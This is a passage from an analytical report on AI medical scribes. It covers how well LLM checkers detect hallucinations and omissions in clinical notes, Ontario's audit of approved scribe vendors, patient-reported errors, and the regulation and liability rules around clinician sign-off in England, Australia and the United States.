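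VeriFact's 93.2% score does not measure the share of hallucinations it catches. If 93% of the statements in a summary were supported, a program that approved everything would score 93% without catching any hallucinations. *VeriFact* (2025), an earlier preprint, reports that the system was good at recognising supported statements, which made up a large share of the AI-written text. The system never labelled a sentence in that text "not addressed".

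*CARE* describes another checker from Stanford and gives a more direct figure. Two clinicians labelled sentences in 46 documents, and the checker flagged 73 of the 83 sentences (88%) they considered hallucinated. The developers had also used most of these documents to set the checker's thresholds, so it may do less well on new ones.

### Why missing facts are harder to find

A model can check "methotrexate 10 mg once daily" by finding methotrexate in the transcript and comparing the two frequencies. To find the missing cough when asked "Is anything missing?", it has no specific text to look up and faces the same open-ended search as a human reviewer. Asking "Does the note mention a dry cough?" gives it something to look up, but the person asking must already know to check for a cough.

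In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion to their August audit of three scribes, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They first needed complete notes from which they could remove a fact. The clinician-written notes in the public datasets were unsuitable because, by their strict standard, all 98 notes they checked had at least one material discrepancy with the transcript. Notes averaged 10.7 such discrepancies in PriMock and 7.1 in ACI-Bench.

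They had models list the facts in each transcript and repair the notes to match. They then made 293 versions with one fact removed and 202 with something added or altered. Removing a fact was difficult because 32% of the facts in a note appeared more than once, and 44% of attempts to remove every trace failed their checks.

LLM judges scored the two versions of each note separately, and the team counted how often the faulty version got the lower score. Ties counted as half, so guessing would give 50%. Across eight designs, the rate was 79% to 94% for added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% for omissions.

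A scribe company has only one version of each note, so the relevant measures are how often the judge flags faulty notes and how often it flags good ones. Two of the designs gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether the note was both accurate and complete. They flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete notes. The other designs flagged fewer than 10% of the notes with an omission.

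#### Remedies that didn't work

Fox and colleagues tried asking the judge eight times, changing how it answered, and rewording its instructions. One judge, which their company uses in its product, had a prompt that said omissions were not errors. Deleting that line didn't help. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised detection of omissions from 13% to 26%, but the judge still flagged 12% of complete notes.

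They also used software to rewrite the prompts. One rewritten prompt did 5.2 percentage points better than the original on the 20 consultations used to select it, but 2.3 points worse on 47 new ones. This is the kind of overfitting that the CREOLA experiments couldn't rule out.

These judges had to answer without first reasoning at length, a restriction companies often impose to save money. When allowed to reason, one judge improved from 57% to 67% on the paired test. A judge from Google's Gemini family also flagged around 20% of notes with omissions while wrongly flagging fewer than 4% of complete ones. The difficulty with detecting omissions therefore depends partly on the model and its settings, but all of these judges remained much better at detecting added or altered content.

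Tests on other tasks had similar results. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), LLM judges did barely better than chance at separating complete from incomplete answers by medical chatbots. *CareTransition-Audit* (2026) had eleven models check 50 discharge summaries for required elements, and none reached an agreement of 0.6 with clinicians, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

### Listing the facts first

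Detection improved when Fox and colleagues turned the search for omissions into a series of lookups. One method does this in separate steps:

1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. Another call removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity, which leaves about 38.
3. A judge decides whether each fact is fully present, partly present or absent in the note.
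4. The software flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

Averaging the verdicts into one score would hide most omissions, because one missing fact in 38 lowers the average by less than three percentage points. At the same rate of false alarms, the rule in step 4 caught 2.7 times as many notes with omissions as averaging did.

The other method uses a single prompt that tells the model to list the facts and then check them. The automatic rewriting software had produced this prompt earlier, but the prompt worked well only once the model had enough space to reason.

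| | Separate steps | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission that it flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Complete notes that it flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reviewer gets | The missing fact, its severity and a quote | A score below 10 |

Even the better detector misses more than 60% of the notes with an omission. Both detectors nearly always fail when the omitted fact appears elsewhere in the note, such as an allergy that is missing from the allergy list but mentioned in the plan. Of 57 such cases, the first detector caught none and the second caught four.

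The separate steps are also poor at finding hallucinations, because an invented sentence doesn't remove any listed fact. A company that uses them also needs a statement checker.

Results changed considerably on 261 notes from the commercial scribes in the August audit. The single prompt flagged 85% of the notes with a confirmed omission, but also 44% of those with no confirmed error. Some of these apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the audit's strict rule excluded. After the team used the same notes to choose a stricter cutoff, the prompt flagged 32% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 5% of those with no confirmed error. A hospital would have to set its own cutoff using notes its clinicians had checked.

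The team designed the separate-steps method, so its commercial interest in evaluation tools matters here too. In ten cases where the method and the best ordinary judge disagreed, a physician who didn't know which judgment came from which sided with the method every time, but that physician was also an author. No outside clinician has checked whether the removed facts belonged in the notes.

#### Letting clinicians choose the facts

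A clinician can also write the list of facts to check for. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026), senior physicians named three facts for each of 30 patients that the patient's discharge summary had to include. Ten models then voted on whether the AI summary contained each fact. The models' vote had an agreement of 0.81 with the majority of a seven-physician panel, while a single physician's agreement with the other six averaged 0.67.

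Naming three facts takes little time, and the team plans to have clinicians do it for live drafts. But the method can't detect a missing fact that nobody listed, such as the cough if the doctor has forgotten it. A doctor who remembers the cough well enough to list it would probably notice that it was missing without the checker.

### Correcting the draft before anyone reads it

A developer can also have the model use a checker's findings to revise its text. Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, with discharge instructions that a small Llama model wrote from hospital records. A detector marked unsupported statements and the model revised them, and this repeated until the detector found no more or the process reached a limit.

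The team then trained the model to prefer the corrected version of each first draft over the original. The trained model no longer needed the detector to generate text. Clinicians counted the hallucinations in each text without knowing which method had produced it.

| Method | Unsupported statements | Contradictions of the source | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Model revises without a detector | 29 | 2 | 31 |
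| Model revises with the best detector | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Model trained on corrected pairs | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Detector-guided revision reduced hallucinations by 24%, and training reduced them by 48%. The first result could easily be luck, because a split at least as uneven as 29 to 22 would occur about 40% of the time if both methods were equally good. The second result is stronger, since the corresponding probability is about 5%. Training reduced only unsupported statements, while contradictions stayed at eight. A wrong dose is a contradiction, so training might not fix the methotrexate error.

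Simply telling the model to improve its draft removed most of the contradictions but added more unsupported statements than it removed, so the total didn't fall. This matters for AI scribes that have a model review its own note, as in CREOLA's Experiment 14.

Training on clinicians' own discharge instructions gave much worse results, with 57 hallucinations. A likely reason is that these instructions, as Jeong and colleagues found with clinicians' edits, often contain information that the model has no source for.

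Self-correction also makes a checker's false alarms more dangerous. A doctor can dismiss a mistaken flag on the cough in a few seconds, but if the model deletes the cough, the false alarm has created an omission that the doctor can't see. Seethakantha and colleagues counted hallucinations but not omissions, so their results don't show how often this happened. A developer could reduce the risk by keeping the first draft and showing the clinician what changed.

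### Whether flags and links help reviewers

A checker that finds errors improves the signed note only if the clinician acts on its flags. There seems to be no study showing that flags or source links help clinicians catch more errors in real clinical work. The closest study is the small *CARE* experiment described earlier, in which the software flagged possible errors in about half of the 75 reviews.

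| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions found by the clinician or flagged by the software | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Omissions the clinician highlighted | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The rise to 79% includes every omission the software flagged, even if the clinician ignored the flag. The rise in what clinicians highlighted themselves was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). In an automatic check of the edited summaries, editing reduced omissions by about 12 percentage points with or without flags. Clinicians also edited flagged hallucinations about as often as unflagged ones (51% and 58%). The flags showed clinicians more omissions, but there is no sign that they improved the final text.

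One reason may be the number of flags. An average review had 25 omission flags, only 18% of which marked a true omission. The problem grows with the length of the chart. In later tests, *CARE* set its thresholds to leave no more than 15% of omissions unflagged on average. This meant flagging 29% of the sentences in the transcript for visit notes, but 66% of the chart, or 236 sentences, for one hospital's discharge summaries.

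Source links don't produce false alarms, but the clinician has to do the checking. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports that paired each section of text with its chart. They said the pairing helped them find information, but reviews took as long as before because they still had to verify everything. Links also lead only from the note to its source, so they don't reveal a symptom, such as a cough, that the note omits.

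### Shared blind spots and unflagged text

Critics of automatic checking worry that the checker will make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the draft. This is certain to happen when the source is wrong. If speech recognition turned "once a week" into "once a day", a checker that reads the transcript will confirm the daily dose. A better checker could not detect the error from the same transcript, but a link to the recording or a comparison with the existing medication list could reveal it.

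Two models from the same family may also misread a correct source in the same way. *CARE* used one GPT model to label errors and a smaller one to find them. When the team deliberately added labelling mistakes that matched the smaller model's own, the share of discharge summaries with an unflagged hallucination rose to 27% at one hospital, above the 15% target. A checker from a different family probably helps, though models trained on similar text may still share some errors.

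Clinicians may also read unflagged text less carefully. The simulations showed that breast-screening readers did much worse on cancers the software had failed to mark. The *CARE* experiment offers weak evidence against this. The flags covered 56.7% of the omissions, and clinicians found another 22.3%. That is about half of what the software missed, the same share that they found without any flags. But they knew they were in a study and spent more than 11 minutes on each review, whereas a doctor with 80 seconds may well look only at the flags.

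### Using checkers to choose which notes to audit

A checker can be useful even if the doctor who signs the note never sees its flags. A hospital could run it on every note and send the flagged ones to a clinician auditor.

Suppose 150 of 1,000 notes contain an omission, close to the share in the August audit. The single prompt, with the stricter cutoff on the scribes' notes, would flag about 48 of these and 44 of the others. The auditor would read 92 notes and find about 48 with omissions, compared with about 14 in 92 notes picked at random. At ten minutes a note, this would take about 15 hours, compared with 167 hours for all 1,000. Running the prompt would cost about $46.

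The checker would not flag the remaining 102 notes with an omission, so the hospital also needs to audit a random sample of the notes that the checker passed. If a sample of 100 contained 11 omissions, the hospital would know that the checker was missing about twice as many as it caught. Auditing only the flagged notes would not reveal this. The hospital could also draw extra notes from riskier groups, such as visits with a new drug, noisy recordings, or the first week after a prompt update, as long as it reports those results separately from the random sample.

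## Official audits, patient reports and rules on sign-off

A hospital can choose how many signed notes to audit, but public bodies decide which AI scribes it may buy and who is responsible for the errors. Most of these bodies rely on clinicians to review every draft as a safeguard. An audit in Ontario shows in unusual detail what clinicians there may have to catch.

### Ontario's test of 20 approved scribes

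Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's purchasing agency, drew up a list of 20 approved AI scribe vendors, which took effect in April 2025. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (12 May 2026) examines how the agency chose them.

The agency gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated conversations between a health professional and a patient. Each vendor ran the recordings through its scribe and sent back the notes. Medical professionals from two provincial health organisations then judged whether the notes were accurate and complete. They found faults in the notes from all 20 approved vendors:

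- Nine scribes fabricated information. Some notes included blood tests or a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned, and some stated that there were "no masses found".
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.
- Seventeen left out key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, and six of those did so in both.

The last result means that 23 of the 40 notes had an omission of this kind.

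Two recordings are far too few to estimate how often these scribes make errors in a clinic. For example, all 12 drug errors could come from one drug name that was hard to hear. The auditors also worked from the evaluators' comments and didn't grade errors by severity, although a wrong drug would usually count as a major error.

On the other hand, the test may have made the scribes look better than they were. The vendors produced the notes on their own premises and only had to sign a statement that they hadn't edited them. A vendor could have run a recording ten times and submitted the best note.

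#### How little accuracy counted

The scoring rules help explain how scribes with these faults ended up on the list. The table shows some of the criteria.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average for approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Data privacy and legal controls | 120 | 83 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| Bias controls | 10 | 6 |
| Total for all criteria | 530 | 405 |

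Vendors needed 371 points in total to pass, with no minimum score for accuracy. A vendor whose notes scored zero for accuracy could have lost another 139 points elsewhere and still passed. A vendor with no points for its presence in Ontario would have needed a perfect score on everything else.

The Auditor General of Ontario recommended giving accuracy, security and bias more weight and setting minimum scores for them. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future but refused to change the weights. It argued that the scores and mandatory requirements together already gave these criteria enough weight. But the mandatory requirements came in an earlier stage, which vendors passed by declaring that they met them.

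One objection to the audit is that vendors have since replaced the versions that Supply Ontario tested. The objection is fair for the error counts, because the tests took place before April 2025 and language models have improved a lot since then. But if the results no longer apply to the current products, they also can't justify keeping those products on the approved list.

#### A box to tick

An Ontario minister responded to the audit by saying that clinicians always review the notes. OntarioMD, one of the organisations that evaluated the notes, had issued guidelines telling doctors to do so. However, the scribes didn't have to prompt doctors to confirm that they had checked a note, so the province has no record of whether they did.

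The auditors recommended that vendors add an attestation step, in which the user confirms that they have reviewed the note. Supply Ontario agreed, but committed only to working with vendors to find out whether mandatory confirmation is feasible in future procurements. That commitment doesn't cover the scribes doctors already use. Health-care providers can also still buy scribes that aren't on the list.

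### Errors that patients found

The Ontario evaluators read notes that no clinician had edited, whereas patients mostly see notes that a clinician has already signed off. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *AI Safety in Health Systems* (2026) points out that patients and families have typically been among the first to detect safety problems, and that existing monitoring systems struggle to detect the new risks from AI.

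Healthwatch England, the official body that represents patients' views, began looking into AI scribes after patients told its local branches about errors in their records. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) describes 44 stories that people chose to send in. Several came from patients who had noticed an error that a health professional had missed.

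In one story, an AI summary gave the patient a wrong diagnosis. The patient, who happened to work in healthcare, recognised the mistake and reported it. Staff eventually corrected the record and called the error a typo. Another patient, who has a communication disability, read AI-generated notes in the NHS app and found that they didn't match what the patient remembered of the appointment or had meant to say. In a favourable story, someone found a clinic letter more accurate than some earlier ones.

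Patients can sometimes catch errors that are very hard for anyone else to find. The woman with the painful knee knows that she takes methotrexate once a week, and she may remember mentioning her cough long after the doctor has forgotten it. But she can only help if she reads the note, and even then she might not realise that the cough matters. She would also have trouble judging a sentence full of medical terms, which may be why it was a health professional who spotted the wrong diagnosis.

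#### When a reviewer was present

In 2025, a London patient was invited to diabetic screening although he didn't have diabetes. An AI-generated summary in his record had listed him as diabetic. According to the NHS, a member of staff noticed the mistake while checking the summary but got distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one.

The reviewer in this case did the difficult work of reviewing the summary, and could truthfully have ticked a box to confirm it if the software had provided one. A screen showing what had changed between the draft and the version about to enter the record would have been a more useful safeguard.

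Some software sends notes out before anyone can review them, and a later review can't undo the disclosure. The Auditor General of Ontario describes a privacy breach of this kind at an Ontario hospital in September 2024, before the approved list existed. An unapproved transcription tool that a former staff member had used recorded patients' information at a meeting and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff.

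#### What collected reports can show

A single well-documented case can prove that an error can get past a reviewer. It can also reveal a cause that nobody thought to test, such as saving the wrong version. But collected reports can't show how common such errors are, because most errors go unreported.

Two AI scribes could lead to the same number of patient reports even if one made ten times as many major errors. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 10,000 of 1 million signed notes contain a major error. If a fifth of the patients read their notes, 30% of those readers notice the error, and 5% of those who notice report it, there will be 30 reports. If only 1,000 notes had a major error and patients read and noticed at the same rates, but half of those who noticed reported it, there would also be 30 reports.

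Patients may also not know that software wrote the note. Healthwatch England commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026. Of the 2,795 who had had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% weren't aware of a scribe being used, though many of those appointments probably didn't involve one. A patient who doesn't know about the scribe will blame the doctor for its mistakes, and the complaint won't appear in any count of AI errors. Patients who know about the scribe may also blame it for something the doctor typed. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes cause more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians writing their own notes.

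England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients without assigning blame, has found similar gaps in official reporting. *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*, an HSSIB report, says the routes for recognising and reporting AI incidents may not be mature enough to give confidence that new risks are being identified. A low number of reported incidents is therefore weak evidence that scribes are safe.

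HSSIB has launched an investigation into how scribes have contributed, or could contribute, to patient harm in adult acute hospitals, and into who is accountable for their safety. *AI Scribes in the NHS* (2026), an article by the law firm Bird & Bird, dates the announcement to 6 August. HSSIB expects to report in summer 2027 and has asked patients and staff to share their experiences before then. Because the investigation focuses on hospitals, its findings may not apply to GP surgeries, where doctors see more patients in a day and usually know them better.

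### The rules in England

In its May report, the Auditor General of Ontario cited the UK as an example. NHS England, which runs the health service there, told NHS organisations in April 2025 to use only scribes registered as Class I medical devices, the lowest-risk category. In a 2025 notice, NHS England also required this registration from companies that wanted to join its registry of scribe suppliers.

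Less than three months after the Ontario report, the UK abandoned this approach for ordinary scribes. On 29 July 2026, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published guidance on which scribes count as medical devices. Under MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), the answer depends on the product's intended purpose, as the manufacturer describes it in instructions, labels and advertising. These are some of its examples:

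| Product | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Summarises a consultation for a clinician to review before it enters the record | No |
| Drafts a discharge summary or letter from the patient's record for a clinician to review | No |
| Summarises a consultation, but the manufacturer claims that it "guides diagnosis" | Yes |
| Adds suggested diagnoses or treatments to the summary | Yes |
| Saves transcripts without review, then chooses and orders follow-up tests | Yes |

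All five of the MHRA's examples of products that aren't medical devices include a clinician who reviews the output. So the regulator seems to assume that a low-risk scribe's output will be reviewed, but nobody has to show that the reviewer catches errors. The guidance leaves it to others to ensure that non-devices are used safely.

The MHRA also tells manufacturers that warnings are the weakest way to reduce a risk. They should first try to design the risk out of the product, then add other protective measures. This approach makes sense for scribes. Leaving the allergy field blank when nobody discussed allergies removes one source of error by design, whereas a banner asking the doctor to check the note is a warning.

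#### What the change took away

Classifying scribes as devices has given patients less protection than it might seem. Manufacturers themselves declare that a product is Class I, and only products in Class IIa and above need certification by an outside body. The MHRA set up an independent expert group, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which criticised this system. It found that self-declaration results in limited understanding of a product's risks and benefits, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

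The more important loss may be the reporting of harm once a scribe is in use. Manufacturers of medical devices must monitor their products and are legally required to report serious incidents to the MHRA, such as a patient coming to serious harm because a device left out a symptom. That requirement doesn't cover a scribe that isn't a device, although its supplier must still meet the NHS's own clinical safety standard for digital products.

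The Royal College of Physicians objects in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision not to regulate all automated voice* that a scribe does more than transcribe, because it also selects what is important enough to include. The college argues that if a scribe omits something relevant, responsibility will fall more heavily on clinicians and NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals. It also warns that regulators could treat two similar products differently because of how their makers advertise them. The MHRA's own examples confirm this, since the same summarising software becomes a medical device once its manufacturer claims that it guides diagnosis.

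The college is right that summarising involves judgment, and the experiments on prompts showed how much a few lines of instructions can change what a note leaves out. But that doesn't mean every scribe should be classed as a medical device. Formal approval of each version could delay the release of a prompt that fixes a dangerous omission, and a Class I label wouldn't have guaranteed that anyone outside the company tested the prompt. In its statement *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), techUK, the technology industry's trade body, welcomes the clarity of the new guidance.

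The BMJ's *AI scribes* reports that doctors and patient advocates object to the ruling because it relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they haven't been trained to assess. One worry is lossy compression, in which software shrinks an audio file by discarding sound it treats as nonessential. If compression removes a quiet "mm-hm", the transcript won't contain it either, so a doctor who checks the note against the transcript won't discover the omission.

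#### What NHS organisations have to do

Most of the remaining safeguards are the responsibility of whoever buys and uses the scribe. In NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health*, now in its third version, NHS England tells organisations to make sure that users review and approve a scribe's output before anyone acts on it. But it doesn't rely on sign-off alone. It also asks organisations to:

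- audit clinical documentation on a continuing basis
- collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer
- ask suppliers for evidence on their rates of errors and omissions
- treat overreliance and automation bias as risks that they need to reduce
- give clinicians a simple way to correct errors without slowing them down much.

This is a good list, and an organisation that followed all of it would learn much more about its notes than it could from sign-off alone. But the list is hard to put into practice. NHS England leaves each organisation to develop its own monitoring framework, and a small GP practice has neither the staff nor the experience of a large hospital.

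The supplier registry offers buyers only limited help. Suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England does a preliminary check that their applications are complete but does not endorse any supplier. Like Ontario's vendors, the suppliers provide much of the evidence about their own products.

The heads of the MHRA and of NHS England's technology division wrote to NHS leaders on the day the MHRA published its guidance. Their letter, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), says that users remain responsible for "reviewing, validating and approving" a scribe's output before anyone relies on it for patient care. It also asks hospital boards to consider automation bias and to secure contract rights to audit suppliers and manage changes, including updates to a supplier's AI model. The right to manage changes could be valuable because a new model needs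 new tests.

#### The National Commission's recommendations

The Commission published its report on 10 September 2026 after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people. According to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint to accelerate safe* (2026), the report recommends continuous monitoring of AI-enabled medical devices in use, a searchable public source of information on their safety, and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA. New models would first be used under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation once they had proved safe.

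These proposals would address some of the weaknesses found in Ontario, where vendors took one test and then stayed on the list. But the proposals on monitoring and safety information are for medical devices, and the MHRA had decided six weeks earlier that ordinary scribes aren't devices. Those proposals may not apply to the software that writes most AI-drafted notes unless the government extends them or changes the definition of a device, which the Commission also wants it to clarify.

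The recommendations on responsibility could matter more for scribes. HTN reports that the Commission wants manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators each to have distinct duties. It also wants contracts to set out who controls which risks. The aim is to keep frontline staff from carrying "the full weight" of responsibility once a product is in use. HSSIB supports this in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), saying that no single organisation can manage the safety of AI. The government and the MHRA have not yet formally responded.

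### Australia and the United States

Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, makes a distinction similar to the MHRA's. It doesn't treat software that only transcribes or summarises a consultation as a medical device, but it does regulate scribes that suggest diagnoses or treatments of their own. Ahpra, the agency that registers Australian health practitioners, expects practitioners to check the records AI drafts for them.

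The 2025 versions of AI transcription tools weren't regulated medical devices under US federal drug and device law, according to Gerke et al. (2025) in *Liability Risks of Ambient Clinical Workflows With Artificial Intelligence for Clinicians, Hospitals*. The Food and Drug Administration, which vets medical devices, therefore has no role in checking them, and Gerke et al. point out that others have to ensure they are safe and effective. Clinicians, hospitals and manufacturers could all face claims if a patient is harmed.

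States can add their own rules. Under California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, a health provider that uses AI to generate a message about a patient's clinical information must disclose this in the message and explain how to reach a human. The law waives both requirements if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message.

There is a reasonable case for the exemption. A doctor who edits a draft and sends it has adopted it as their own, and labeling every such reply might make patients distrust good advice. The exemption also gives clinics a reason to have someone review their messages, since reviewed messages don't need a label.

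But AB 3030 treats a reply that a doctor skimmed for five seconds the same as one checked against the chart. The faulty replies that physicians missed in the portal simulation could go out without an AI label, although patients would have had good reason to be careful with them. A patient who knew that AI had drafted the reply about a child's "stomach bug" might have phoned the clinic sooner.

Patients seem to want to know about AI use even when a professional is involved. In the Healthwatch England poll, 81% wanted health professionals to tell them about an AI scribe and ask for consent before using it. The question was about appointments rather than messages, but a clinic could easily tell patients that AI drafted a reply and a doctor checked it.

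### Whether a signature makes a note accurate

These rules differ on who has to register what, but they are all based on the assumption that a note is safe enough once a clinician has reviewed and approved it.

#### The case for sign-off

The clinician was at the visit, so they know whether they examined the patient's chest and whether the patient winced. A transcript doesn't record a wince, and a company can't check a note against anything its microphone didn't pick up. Even a reviewer who catches only a third of the errors prevents some harm, and dropping the sign-off requirement would lose that benefit immediately.

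A person also has to be accountable for the record. A patient who finds a mistake needs someone who can explain and correct it, and a clinician with a professional licence to protect has a strong reason to read the record before signing. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI initiative, argues that accountability can't be automated and that a person has to retain "meaningful authority".

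In the Healthwatch England poll, 69% said they would feel more comfortable with scribes if the professional clearly committed to checking the content for accuracy.

#### Where it breaks down

A signature ensures that a note is accurate only if the clinician has read the note, recognised any errors, corrected them and saved the corrected version, and the signature does not show whether the clinician took these steps.

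The first step can easily fail. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, physicians signed dictated notes that still contained a transcriptionist's question marks. The second step fails when the note omits something, because there is nothing in the text for the reader to recognise. In the London case, the reviewer corrected the error but failed at the last step.

Better tools and training may help less than policymakers hope. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Nicholson Price's work on medical AI in general. Clinicians often fail to identify flawed models even when they have tools that explain the output. Price expects knowledge of AI to improve as medical schools teach it, but he thinks automation bias will persist under pressure and that rushed workloads leave little room for oversight. If he is right, a rule requiring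 careful review will work worst in the poorly funded clinics where staff are most rushed.

ai@cam reaches a similar conclusion. Without care, it argues, having a human in the loop becomes superficial, and a person remains nominally responsible for a decision that the system has already shaped. A scribe does this whenever it selects what goes into a note. The doctor can change anything on the page, but the software has largely decided what the doctor will think about while reading.

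#### What an attestation adds

The attestation that Ontario's auditors want would at least make clinicians pause before signing. It would also remind new users that the draft isn't finished and make it harder for a clinician to claim later that the software had filed the note without them.

But the software would record only a click. A GP who sees 26 patients a day on 220 days a year would tick the box 5,720 times, and after the first few weeks it would probably take no more thought than accepting cookies on a website. Doctors who don't read their notes would tick it along with those who do, so a tick wouldn't show that a note had been read.

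The time between opening a draft and approving it would be more informative. A doctor who approves a full-length note after five seconds can't have read it properly, though one who keeps a draft open for ten minutes may have been doing something else. A hospital could use very short times to choose which notes to audit. It should be careful about using them to discipline doctors, who would quickly learn to leave the window open.

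Vendors could also replace the general statement with specific questions. Before signing, the doctor might have to confirm the dose of each new drug, with the matching line of the transcript beside it. This would be much harder to do without reading, and it would probably catch the daily methotrexate. But it would take longer, and a doctor who has just answered six questions may feel the rest of the note needs no checking.

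#### Who should pay for the errors that remain

Suppose the doctor signs the note with the daily dose, a colleague follows it, and the patient is seriously harmed. NHS England has told GPs that they or their practices are liable, but its current guidance describes liability for AI as "complex and largely uncharted", with little case law. It says a trust or GP practice can remain liable if nobody else clearly is, or if the supplier lacks enough insurance, because it can't hand its duty of care to another party. The trust or practice can still try to recover the money from the supplier. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, has published guidance on how its indemnity schemes apply to AI.

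A doctor with 80 seconds for a note can't check it against a nine-minute transcript, however heavy the penalty for mistakes. This limits the usual argument for making the signer liable, which is that people take more care when they can be penalized. Making that doctor bear the whole loss mostly changes who pays, and it may lead some doctors to give up a tool that helps them on balance.

Liability could have more effect on suppliers, because a company that finds a fault in its prompt can correct millions of notes, while a doctor corrects them one at a time. If customers pay for every error that gets past review, the company has less financial reason to look for those errors, especially since they don't show up in its edit logs.

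If suppliers bore all the liability instead, doctors might read notes less carefully, and suppliers might protect themselves by producing longer notes that hedge every statement. A contract could divide liability according to who was better able to prevent the error. The doctor would be liable for a recorded examination that never took place, since anyone who was in the room could spot it, and the supplier for an update that started dropping allergies from notes across the country. Many errors would fall in between, including the methotrexate one, where the scribe got the dose wrong and the doctor had every opportunity to notice.

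To share liability in this way, the parties would need to know what the software wrote and what the doctor changed. They would have to keep the draft, the signed note, the version numbers of the model and prompt, and ideally the recording. Keeping recordings conflicts with deleting them promptly to protect privacy. One compromise would be to keep a small random sample for audits, with patients' consent, and delete the rest on schedule.

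Supply Ontario is in a good position to test attestation before requiring it. It could give two groups of doctors the same scribe, with a confirmation step for only one group, then have both review identical drafts with planted errors and count the errors that remain. If the step raised the share of errors caught from 33% to 50%, about 130 planted errors per group would usually be enough to detect the difference, though somewhat more would be needed if each doctor reviewed several faulty drafts. If the step made no difference, the province could leave it out and spare its doctors millions of clicks.
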